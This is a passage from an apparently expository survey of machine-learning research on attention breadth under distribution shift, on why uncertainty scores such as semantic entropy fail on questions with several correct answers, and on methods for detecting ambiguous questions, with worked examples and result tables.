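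A simplified head shows how this can happen. Suppose the prompt contains the example values 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 and a new input x, and the logit of an item with value x(i) is x · x(i). At x = 0.9, the four logits are 0.45, −0.27, 0.72 and 0.81, and the effective number of items is 3.6. At x = 9, the new input's own logit is 81 and the next highest is 7.2, so the new input receives practically all the weight.

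Narrow attention may not have caused the model's errors, and flattening it may not help. Naim and colleagues tested this with a second kind of shift, in which the inputs stayed between −1 and 1 but the coefficients came from a wider range. The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines.

| Model | Familiar coefficients | Coefficients up to 5 | Coefficients up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.000009 | 4.3 | 27.1 |
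| Temperature of 2, applied after training | 0.0002 | 4.2 | 30.0 |
| Almost even weights, applied after training | 0.27 | 8.9 | 40.8 |
| Higher temperature during training too | 0.000007 | 4.8 | 30.4 |
| No attention, averages the examples | 0.00007 | 7.8 | 41.9 |

Flattening the attention weights did not restore accuracy, and a network with no attention failed in much the same way. Ordinary least squares, which fits a line to the points, remained exact. Narrow attention is therefore not the only cause of such failures, and may not be the main one. The experiment doesn't show how much narrowing contributes, though, because the researchers measured narrowing under one kind of shift and tested flattening under the other.

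*SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025), a related paper with three of the same authors, makes a stronger case that narrowing does harm. The researchers trained transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a sequence contained the number 70, that number received almost all the attention weight, and the model classified the sequence as positive even if it contained negative numbers. The model could still tell the sign of any single number, however large, so the error came from how it combined the numbers.

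The paper's remedy, called SSA, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. A positive logit z gets a score of (1 + bz)^r and a negative one gets (1 + b|z|)^(−r), where b and r are learned. Each item's weight is its score divided by the sum of all scores. With logits of 10 and 1, softmax gives the second item 0.01% of the weight, while SSA with b = 1 and r = 1.5 gives it 7%.

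SSA reduced errors on longer sequences and on sequences with extreme values, while raising the softmax temperature did not help. SSA still failed when inputs and functions both shifted strongly. It also lowered a small language model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by about 10% both on text like its training data and on Wikipedia, so the improvement was hardly larger under distribution shift.

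### A shift that may widen attention

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers*, argue that a change over time can spread attention too widely. Their models predict whether two members of a network, such as two countries that trade, will interact, based on each one's past interactions. On nine standard datasets, the models were less accurate the more the test period differed from the training period, with correlations ranging from −0.81 to −0.93.

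Zhang and colleagues identified critical nodes in each history, meaning neighbours with many connections or with stable, repeated ones. On data about the US Congress, hiding these nodes from one model lowered its average precision from 71.1 to 57.4, while hiding the same number of random neighbours lowered it only to 61.6. (A score of 100 means that the model ranks every real interaction above every false one.) The critical nodes were therefore useful, but the models did poorly on the most shifted datasets even with all of these nodes present. The researchers suggest that a shift makes the logits more alike, which leaves too little weight on the critical nodes.

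A test of this used differential attention, which computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. This cancels weight that both sets spread over the same items. Putting differential attention into three existing models raised their average scores by 2.9 to 8.3 points. For one of the models, the gains on the three most shifted datasets were 11, 24 and 26 points.

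These results show that the kind of attention matters a great deal under this shift, but they are weaker evidence that the shift widened attention. The entropy measurements compare differential with ordinary attention, not the same model before and after the shift. They also don't show wider attention on more shifted data. With ordinary attention, the two most shifted datasets had the lowest entropies of all nine, at 2.91 and 3.23, while Reddit, the least shifted, had 3.84. (Raw entropies from different datasets are hard to compare anyway if the histories differ in length.)

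Sharper attention also did not always put more weight on the critical nodes. On the trade data, differential attention raised their share of the weight from 74% to 97%. On the Congress data, it lowered the entropy from 2.91 to 2.31, but the critical nodes' share rose only from 77.7% to 78.0%.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, some heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to 1, so it can't give every token a low weight, but it can keep its output small by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

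Sinks can make measures of breadth misleading. If a head gives half its weight to the first token and spreads the other half evenly over 100 others, the effective number of items is 20. If the first token's share rises to 90%, the effective number falls to 2.2, although the head still spreads the remaining weight evenly over the same 100 tokens. Measuring breadth with and without the first token would show whether a sink caused the change.

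### Whether attention weights explain outputs

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution to the output, which also depends on the values. If one item has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the second contributes more than fifty times as much. In the later layers of a transformer, each position also contains information from other positions, so a weight on one word's position also applies to information from other words.

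Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) started a long dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks, an older type of language network, with a layer of attention on top. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance scores. They also found very different weights for the same input that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if such different sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither can be called the reason for it.

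Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative attention weights separately for each input instead of training a model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models that made similar predictions with different attention weights, but these weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words mattered. They also found that on some datasets a model with fixed, even weights did almost as well, so there was little for attention to explain.

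The two papers use partly different definitions of an explanation. Attention weights don't qualify if an explanation has to be the only possible account of a prediction, but they sometimes can if a plausible account is enough. For monitoring, a developer needs to know whether a change in the attention weights affects the output, and can test this by changing them and running the model again. In the regression experiment, making the weights almost equal raised the error on familiar data from 0.000009 to 0.27, so the model did depend on them.

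### What a change in breadth can show

If the model and input length stay the same, a change in average breadth can signal drift, as a change in attributions can. As inputs get longer, a developer can plot exp(H) against input length n for a head that is supposed to pick out a few items. If exp(H) grows in proportion to n, the head is no longer picking out only a few.

Whether attention widens or narrows doesn't show what went wrong, or whether anything did. Attention can widen because a head can no longer single out the right item, because a longer document contains more relevant passages, or because an attention sink receives less weight. It can narrow because of one extreme value, because the answer is now obvious, or because a sink receives more weight. In the experiments above, sharper attention went with better predictions on the network data, but with worse predictions when a sequence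 contained the number 70.

The best kind of attention can also vary with the text. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) compared small language models that used softmax with models that used the sigmoid function, which sets each item's weight independently. Their perplexities were almost the same on familiar text (21.3 and 21.8). The sigmoid model had much lower perplexity on scientific papers (77 against 105), while the softmax model had lower perplexity on tweets (134 against 153). They suggest that a few words carry most of the meaning in a tweet, while a paper's meaning depends on many distant passages.

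### Attention pooling in a detector

Attention can also help detect unfamiliar inputs without measuring the breadth of the model's own heads. A common detector averages the feature vectors a language model produces for each token and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly. If a familiar text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both averages are (0, 0).

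Their detector replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns a query w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β · w · z), where β controls how sharply the weights differ. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of w · z is 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens get equal weights and their weighted average is 0, so the detector can distinguish the two texts. With β = 0, all the weights are equal, and with enough queries the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

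Hofmann and colleagues tested the detector on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The unfamiliar inputs came from four other sources, including CNN articles and chat conversations. The table gives FPR@95 for scores based on the input text, with no unfamiliar examples in training.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Average of four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the average | 92.2% | 39.7% |
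| Deep SVDD, the best earlier method | 74.2% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 4.7% |

On English–French translation, the improvement was much smaller, from 77.1% to 70.4%. The detector learns its own queries and applies them to the model's features, so these results show that weighting tokens selectively helps, but not that wide or narrow attention in the model itself indicates unfamiliar input.

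## Questions with several correct answers: why uncertainty scores fail

Entropy can measure how widely a language model's answers to the same question vary. High entropy may mean that the model has not learned the answer or that the question has several correct answers. For example, "Which medication can people take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas, while "Which hormone do people with type 1 diabetes lack?" has one, insulin.

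Most tests of uncertainty scores use questions with only one correct answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the scores do well because of this choice.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered a multiple-choice question with D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three answers have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits.

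Free-form answers need another step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups the answers first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed it as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question (ten in the main experiments).
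2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the resulting distribution over groups.

If the model's probabilities are not available, the developer can use each group's share of the samples instead, as in the multiple-choice example.

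Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicted wrong answers, using six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 79.0, compared with 69.1 for entropy without grouping. However, the grouping can go wrong. In one case, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups, which made the model appear uncertain about when a television service had launched.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. The researchers state that they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

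### Ensembles and probes

A developer can also ask several models the same question and use mutual information to measure how much they disagree, as with an ensemble of image classifiers. Training several large language models is expensive, so Tomov and colleagues used three existing ones from different companies as their ensemble.

The third approach uses a probe, a small model that predicts uncertainty or error from a language model's hidden states (its internal features). A probe needs only one pass through the language model, but it requires labelled examples and can be less accurate on new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 68.7 and did worse when they trained it on a different set of questions.

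### When only one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p*:

−Σ p*(y) log p(y) = H(p*) + Σ p*(y) log(p*(y)/p(y))

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which they define as the epistemic uncertainty. (It equals Paplhám and colleagues' regret when the loss is −log p(y).)

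If only one answer is right, the first term is 0 and the divergence is −log p(right answer). If there are two possible answers and the model's entropy is at least 0.88 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 70%, so the divergence is at least −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits. High entropy therefore guarantees a minimum level of epistemic uncertainty.

A model can have low entropy on a question and still be wrong, but if its average loss is low, this can't happen very often. Suppose it gives its top answer a probability of at least 95% on 80% of questions. When such an answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 5%, so the loss is at least 4.3 bits. If the average loss is 0.43 bits, such errors can occur on at most 10% of all questions, or one in eight of the confident ones.

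The average can hide much worse results on particular questions. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, which models learn from their training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 58 for semantic entropy on this test, compared with 77 to 92 for probes. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object more generally that most uncertainty scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

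An ensemble can catch some of these errors. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), one model wrote three programs that all contained the same mistake, so their semantic entropy was 0. Adding programs from the other models in the ensemble revealed disagreement.

### When several answers are right

The link between entropy and epistemic uncertainty depends on there being one right answer. The table shows two possible models and two possible truths.

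| Model's probabilities | True distribution | Model's entropy | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | Only the first answer is right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99–1 | Only the first answer is right | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 99–1 | 50–50 | 0.08 bits | 2.33 bits |

The first two rows have the same output, but the divergence is log 2 (1 bit) in one and 0 in the other. In these examples, the model with lower entropy is closer to the truth if only one answer is right, but farther from it if the truth is 50–50.

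Tomov and colleagues' non-identifiability result proves in general that a score computed only from a model's predicted distribution p can't distinguish a correct prediction from a badly wrong one. For any p over K answers, the true distribution could equal p, in which case the divergence between them is 0. But the only right answer could also be the one the model rates least likely. The divergence is then at least log K, because p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on p.

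Ensembles have the same problem. If three models each assign all their probability to a different answer, their mutual information is as high as it can be. But their average gives each answer a probability of one third, which is exactly right if all three answers are equally likely to be correct.

The result concerns the worst case, like the proof that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift. A score could still be useful if, in practice, high entropy usually came from ignorance. Testing this requires questions with known answer distributions.

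### Answer distributions from Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues built two such datasets, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions), by adding answer distributions to existing collections. They first reworded each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the correct answers. A language model checked whether each passage stated the fact.

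For a question about the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a distribution of 35%, 36% and 29%. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. They dropped any question for which one of the answers had no passages.

They tested base and instruct versions (the latter trained further to follow instructions) of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They sampled 30 answers per question to estimate semantic entropy. For comparison, they used TriviaQA and treated each of its questions as having one answer. The measure in the table, which is similar to AUROC, is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. Guessing would score 50. The table gives the range across the six models.

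| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91 | 52–59 | 57–67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 69–79 | 49–56 | 56–64 |
| Mutual information of three models | 85–87 | 50–51 | 58–60 |
| Linear probe | 65–75 | 57–65 | 56–59 |
| Neural-network probe | 69–80 | 56–64 | 61–62 |

Every method did worse on the questions with several answers. Iterative prompting, which tests whether a model changes its answer when the prompt suggests another one, was designed for such questions but scored only 53 to 60 on MAQA*. On the most ambiguous questions, several uncertainty scores did worse than guessing, as expected from the table of 50–50 and 99–1 models. The methods failed less badly on AmbigQA*, where many of the true distributions put nearly all the probability on one answer.

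The non-identifiability result does not cover probes, because hidden states can contain information that the answers don't. The evidence against probes is only empirical, and 468 questions is not many for training a probe on thousands of features. However, the probes did no better overall on AmbigQA*, which has more than five times as many questions.

All these models are small and now old, and they answered in a word or phrase without reasoning first. Using larger models may not solve the problem. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 78 to 93 on TriviaQA but fell from 69 to 52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often give varied answers because they haven't learned the right ones, whereas large models more often do so because the question has several correct answers.

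### Whether passage counts are a fair standard

Tomov and colleagues justify the counts by arguing that an ideal model with unlimited training data would reproduce the frequencies in that data. They concede that nobody has shown language models approach the distribution of these counts. Two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions. But both include Wikipedia, and the agreement shows only that the counts are stable, not that a good model should match them.

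For many questions, it isn't clear why a model's probabilities should match how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. Elsa and Anna are both correct answers, even if Wikipedia mentions one more often. Consider a model that always answers "oxygen" to the question about the fire triangle. It is never wrong, but its divergence from Wikipedia's proportions is about 3.1 bits if the two missing answers get a probability of 1% each, as in the experiment. A model that gives a wrong answer half the time, and otherwise names the three components in Wikipedia's proportions, has a divergence of only 1 bit. By this measure, the model that is always right has more epistemic uncertainty than the one that is wrong half the time.

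This matters most for instruct models, which gave the same answer every time to most questions. That repetition doesn't hurt someone who wants just one component of the fire triangle. Divergence is a better standard when the proportions matter, such as when a doctor asks which of several diseases is likely to explain a symptom.

Errors in the counts could also make the scores look worse than they are. When Tomov and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in small counts, semantic entropy's score for Gemma 3 12B on MAQA* fell from 55 to as low as 50. They take this as support for their conclusion, but it also shows that less certain answer distributions lower the scores. Errors in the original counts may therefore explain part of the drop from TriviaQA.

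*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) avoids counting by simulating the process that produces each outcome. For example, a model reads a memo about a company and estimates the chance that it will default on its debts. The memo omits some of the facts that determine the outcome, but the exact probability is known from the simulation (12.3% in one case). The paper measures how far the estimates of 16 current models diverge from these probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on simulated peer reviews, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks, credit risk and hidden messages in file names. These results show how accurate the models' estimates are, but not whether semantic entropy could identify the inaccurate ones. The tasks also involve uncertain events rather than questions with several equally correct answers.

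### Asking for all the answers

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *MAQA*, the source of the questions in MAQA*. They asked models to list every correct answer, such as all the judges in the first season of a talent show, and tested whether uncertainty scores predicted how many of the listed answers were right. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Questions with one answer | Questions with several |
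|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each answer's first token, factual questions | 74.9 | 68.2 |
| Entropy of each answer's first token, all questions | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Agreement between five responses, factual questions | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| Agreement between five responses, all questions | 78.7 | 78.1 |
| Stated confidence, all questions | 62.4 | 59.4 |

Entropy became somewhat less useful, but agreement between responses remained almost as useful as before. The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ. A question that asks for the whole list has only one complete answer, which a model that has learned the list can give every time. Variation between a model's responses therefore again suggests that it doesn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues also measured whether answers were correct, not whether their probabilities matched a distribution.

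Developers may be able to avoid the problem by asking the model for all the correct answers when the list is short. This won't work for questions such as "Name an animal that lives in the desert", which has too many correct answers to list.

### The same topics with three sources of uncertainty

The experiments so far do not show whether the scores fail when a model is asked for only one answer and any correct one counts. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this on 539 sets of three questions, with each set on a single topic. The first question has one right answer. The second accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, such as which building the person means.

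This comparison is better controlled than one between TriviaQA and MAQA*, whose questions also differ in other ways. The researchers tested about twenty scores on the instruct versions of the same three models that Tomov and colleagues used. The models were right more often on questions with several answers (71% to 77%) than on those with one (65% to 69%), but the scores were more closely related to correctness on questions with one answer. Using Wikipedia counts as the standard therefore does not fully explain the scores' weakness on questions with several answers.

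An uncertainty score based on an answer's probability can be high even when the model is never wrong, because the correct answers share the probability. If N answers are equally good and a model gives each a probability of 1/N, the score −log p is log N for every answer. For example, if a question asks for a desert animal and the model divides its probability equally among eight correct ones, each gets a score of 3 bits. Scores based on agreement between answers have a similar problem, because two different answers can both be right.

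No type of score was always best. Combinations of agreement and token probabilities did best on questions with one answer, while token probabilities alone could do better on questions with several. On a mixture of the first and third kinds of question, where the right response to the third kind was to ask for clarification, asking the model to state its confidence worked well, especially for the largest model. A developer who doesn't know which kinds of question users will ask can't choose the best score in advance.

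### Adding information about ambiguity

If entropy means different things for different questions, a developer could first estimate whether a question is ambiguous and then interpret the entropy accordingly. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried this with six uncertainty scores. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any accepted answer.

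One of their methods trains two error predictors, E_u for unambiguous questions and E_a for ambiguous ones, and combines them:

predicted error = (1 − a) · E_u(x) + a · E_a(x)

Here x is one or more uncertainty scores, and a is either an ambiguity label (0 or 1) or a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is ambiguous. High entropy can then be a strong sign of error for unambiguous questions and a weak one for ambiguous questions.

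They measured success with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting the most uncertain answers removes all the errors first and 0 if it does no better than rejecting answers at random. These are results for Qwen3-14B:

| Questions | Uncertainty scores | No ambiguity information | Labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
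| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Information about ambiguity helped, and a classifier's predictions of ambiguity often helped more than the labels, even though the classifier made many mistakes. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label.

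Another possible explanation is that the classifier also provides information unrelated to ambiguity. It can use other uncertainty scores and the model's hidden states, which may help predict errors directly. The results for iterative prompting support this explanation, because the ambiguity labels didn't help while the classifier's predictions nearly tripled the ratio. The gains were also much smaller when the error predictor already had all six scores. The labels for TriviaQA came from a language model, so errors in them may be part of the reason the predictions helped more. The figures may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions.

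*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a separate output for each kind of uncertainty. One output learns to predict the entropy of people's labels or of a known answer distribution, and the other the size of the model's own errors. If three of five people label a review "positive" and two label it "unknown", the first output's target is the entropy of a 60–40 split, or 0.97 bits.

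This doesn't contradict the non-identifiability result, which covers only scores computed from the model's distribution over answers. The two outputs are trained on information that this distribution doesn't contain. On five datasets, including MAQA* and AmbigQA*, they were much less correlated than the usual estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukherjee and colleagues also checked each output separately, because low correlation doesn't show that either one measures what it should. The first output followed disagreement between people, and the second responded more to prediction errors and to the amount of training data. The method needs examples with several people's labels or a known answer distribution, which most training sets lack.

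## Questions with several readings: detecting the ambiguity itself

The question "When did the team win the championship?" doesn't specify which team or championship. A language model can still reply with a year, and the person who asked may not notice that the year is for a different team. Each reading of the question has its own answer, and only the person who asked knows which reading they meant. This differs from a question such as "Name one component of the fire triangle", for which any of several answers will do.

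A system has to detect the ambiguity before it can ask for clarification or interpret its uncertainty scores correctly.

### AmbigQA and AmbiEnt

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examines 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, and when they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer. More than half of the development and test questions were ambiguous. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has two answers, because it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common causes of ambiguity were unclear references to events (39%) and to properties (27%), such as whether an episode count includes a special.

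Annotators miss many of these readings because finding them takes some research. When two workers independently listed the answers to the same question, their lists had an average overlap (F1) of 60.8, where 100 means identical lists. For the development and test questions, another worker then checked and merged the lists.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A pair is ambiguous if different readings lead to different labels, as they do for 35.2% of the pairs. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if it means they are married to each other, but not if it only means that each has a spouse.

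Nine crowdworkers each chose one label for every ambiguous pair. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with versions that had only one reading, agreement rose to 0.67, so the ambiguity caused much of the disagreement. The workers had more trouble judging whether a reading was valid. They accepted 96.7% of the readings that linguists had written, but also 46.7% of the decoys, which were slightly distorted copies of the original sentence.

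In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, wrote correct readings for 32% of the ambiguous pairs. Newer models have since made other ways of detecting ambiguity practical.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest method is to ask a model whether a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Most of the models recognised the majority of ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80% of them, but also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 erred the other way, correctly classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

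High accuracy on ambiguous questions therefore means little by itself. A model that flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones is only slightly better than one that flags questions at random.

### Comparing answers to different clarifications

Sampling several answers to a question and measuring how much they vary, as semantic entropy does, mixes ambiguity with ignorance. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate the two:

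1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "'This country' refers to the US."
2. The answering model gives several answers to each clarified question.
3. A language model groups answers with the same meaning, which gives a distribution of answers for each clarification.
4. The developer averages these distributions and splits the entropy of the average into two parts:

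total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification

This is the same formula used for an ensemble of networks, but the meanings of its two parts are swapped. Here one model receives different versions of the question, so disagreement between its answers indicates ambiguity, and the remaining entropy indicates missing knowledge.

Suppose the clarifications are "the US" and "France". If the model always gives one name for the US and another for France, the total entropy is 1 bit, all from ambiguity. If it gives each of those names half the time for either country, the total is still 1 bit, but all from ignorance.

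Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9 |
| Asking the model whether the question is ambiguous | 55.0 |
| Clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 67.1 |
| Clarifications from GPT-4 | 71.7 |
| Clarifications written by people | 89.8 |

The last row suggests that the main difficulty is finding the readings. But it probably overstates what better clarifications could achieve, because people wrote several versions of a question only if they had already judged it ambiguous.

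*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports less favourable results from a later test of the method. On AmbigQA with GPT-4, its AUROC was 60.7, only 3.5 points above semantic entropy. On AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 55.4, slightly below semantic entropy.

### Edits that do not interpret the question

In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to detectors that let a language model rewrite the question. A model has to understand a question to rephrase it, and understanding an ambiguous question usually means choosing a reading. If the model rewrites "the team" as "the Lakers", the answers to the rewritten questions may agree even though the original was ambiguous. The objection is strongest for paraphrases, which are supposed to preserve every reading. Each clarification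 is supposed to pick one reading, so a set of clarifications fails only if they all pick the same one or leave some out.

Their own detector makes small edits by fixed rules that don't depend on what the question means:

1. Apply every rule that fits the question. The rules include swapping a word for a synonym from a dictionary, expanding "Who's" to "Who is", replacing "Who" with "Which person" and adding "Hey so" at the start.
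2. Ask the model the original question five times and each edited version once.
3. Measure how much all the answers differ in meaning. A large spread suggests ambiguity.

A second variant uses the model's internal signals, such as gradients, to find the three words that most affect its output, and edits only those words. It requires access to the model's weights.

Chen and colleagues used four datasets: questions from conversations about a text, AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, and two sets of questions about pictures. For the picture questions, they replaced Qwen3 and Llama with vision models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The baselines were asking the model directly and three measures of how much repeated answers differ, including semantic entropy. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets.

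| Model | Baselines | Fixed rules | Internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 48.8–57.0 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.1–58.8 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 52.6–57.5 | 63.5 | 61.3 |

Both variants beat the baselines on average, but they are weak detectors. With an AUROC of 64, a detector gives a random clear question a higher ambiguity score than a random ambiguous one 36% of the time. On the AmbigQA questions, the fixed rules scored 63.0 with Qwen3 but 50.1 with Llama and 51.6 with Gemma, both close to chance. All the models are small, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The main comparison left out clarification ensembling, so it doesn't show that avoiding interpretation works better than generating many interpretations.

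Some direct evidence supports the objection to paraphrases. On one of the picture datasets, replacing the edits with paraphrases from a language model lowered AUROC from 70.8 to 63.7. Having a language model apply the same fixed rules lowered AUROC in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.0 points.

The edits also detect instability unrelated to ambiguity. In one test on pictures, 22 of the 46 false alarms were counting questions, which were probably hard for the model. Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen3 the most unstable edited versions of each AmbigQA question, with its answers to them, and let it try again. Accuracy rose by 14 points on ambiguous questions and by 18 on clear ones, so the edits that changed the answers helped at least as much when the question had only one reading.

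### Locating the ambiguous words

ShaQ, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, divides a question's ambiguity among its parts so that a user can see what to clarify. A single score for the whole question doesn't show this. One language model marks the phrases that have several readings, and another writes possible readings for each phrase. The answering model then responds to every combination of readings, and the developer calculates how much clarifying some of the phrases lowers the entropy of the answers. Each phrase's share of the ambiguity is its Shapley value, with phrases taking the place of the input features in the income models.

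Suppose "the team" could be the Reds or the Blues, and "the championship" could be the league or the cup. The Reds won both in 1998, while the Blues won the league in 2005 and the cup in 2010. If all four combinations are equally likely, 1998 has a probability of one half and the other two years one quarter each, so the entropy of the answer is 1.5 bits. Learning which team the person means removes 1 bit on average, and learning which championship removes 0.5 bits, whichever the system learns first. A system that can ask only one question should therefore ask about the team.

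The table compares the AUROC of ShaQ with that of clarification ensembling, both as Lee and colleagues measured them.

| Dataset and answering model | Clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 60.7 | 65.8 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | 55.4 | 77.7 |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.7 | 72.0 |

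ShaQ has a large lead on AmbiEnt, but its lead on AmbigQA is small and disappears with GPT-5.4 mini. This may be because the ambiguity in an AmbiEnt sentence usually comes from a phrase that a linguist can identify, whereas many AmbigQA questions look clear until the reader learns, for instance, that a film had both a premiere and a general release.

Lee and colleagues also had a language model play a user revising ambiguous questions with the help of these scores. With ShaQ, the model changed 5.5 words on average, compared with 6.5 to 7.5 when it had only a single score for the whole question. But the entropy of the answers fell by only about a tenth, from 0.375 to 0.337. Simulated medical interviews provide more persuasive evidence. In one, the patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", ShaQ marked the phrase as ambiguous between pus and blood, and the doctor next asked about blood.

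### Signals inside the model

A developer can also train a probe to predict ambiguity from a model's hidden states. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to compare the features available to such a classifier. The table gives the AUROC of each feature on its own.

| Feature | AmbigQA | NCQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six uncertainty scores | 54–55 | 50–57 | 56–57 |
| Final layer | 71 | 49 | 54 |
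| Layer 15, near the middle | 73 | 60 | 56 |

On AmbigQA, the middle layer contains much more information about ambiguity than the uncertainty scores do, but its advantage is small or absent on the other two datasets.

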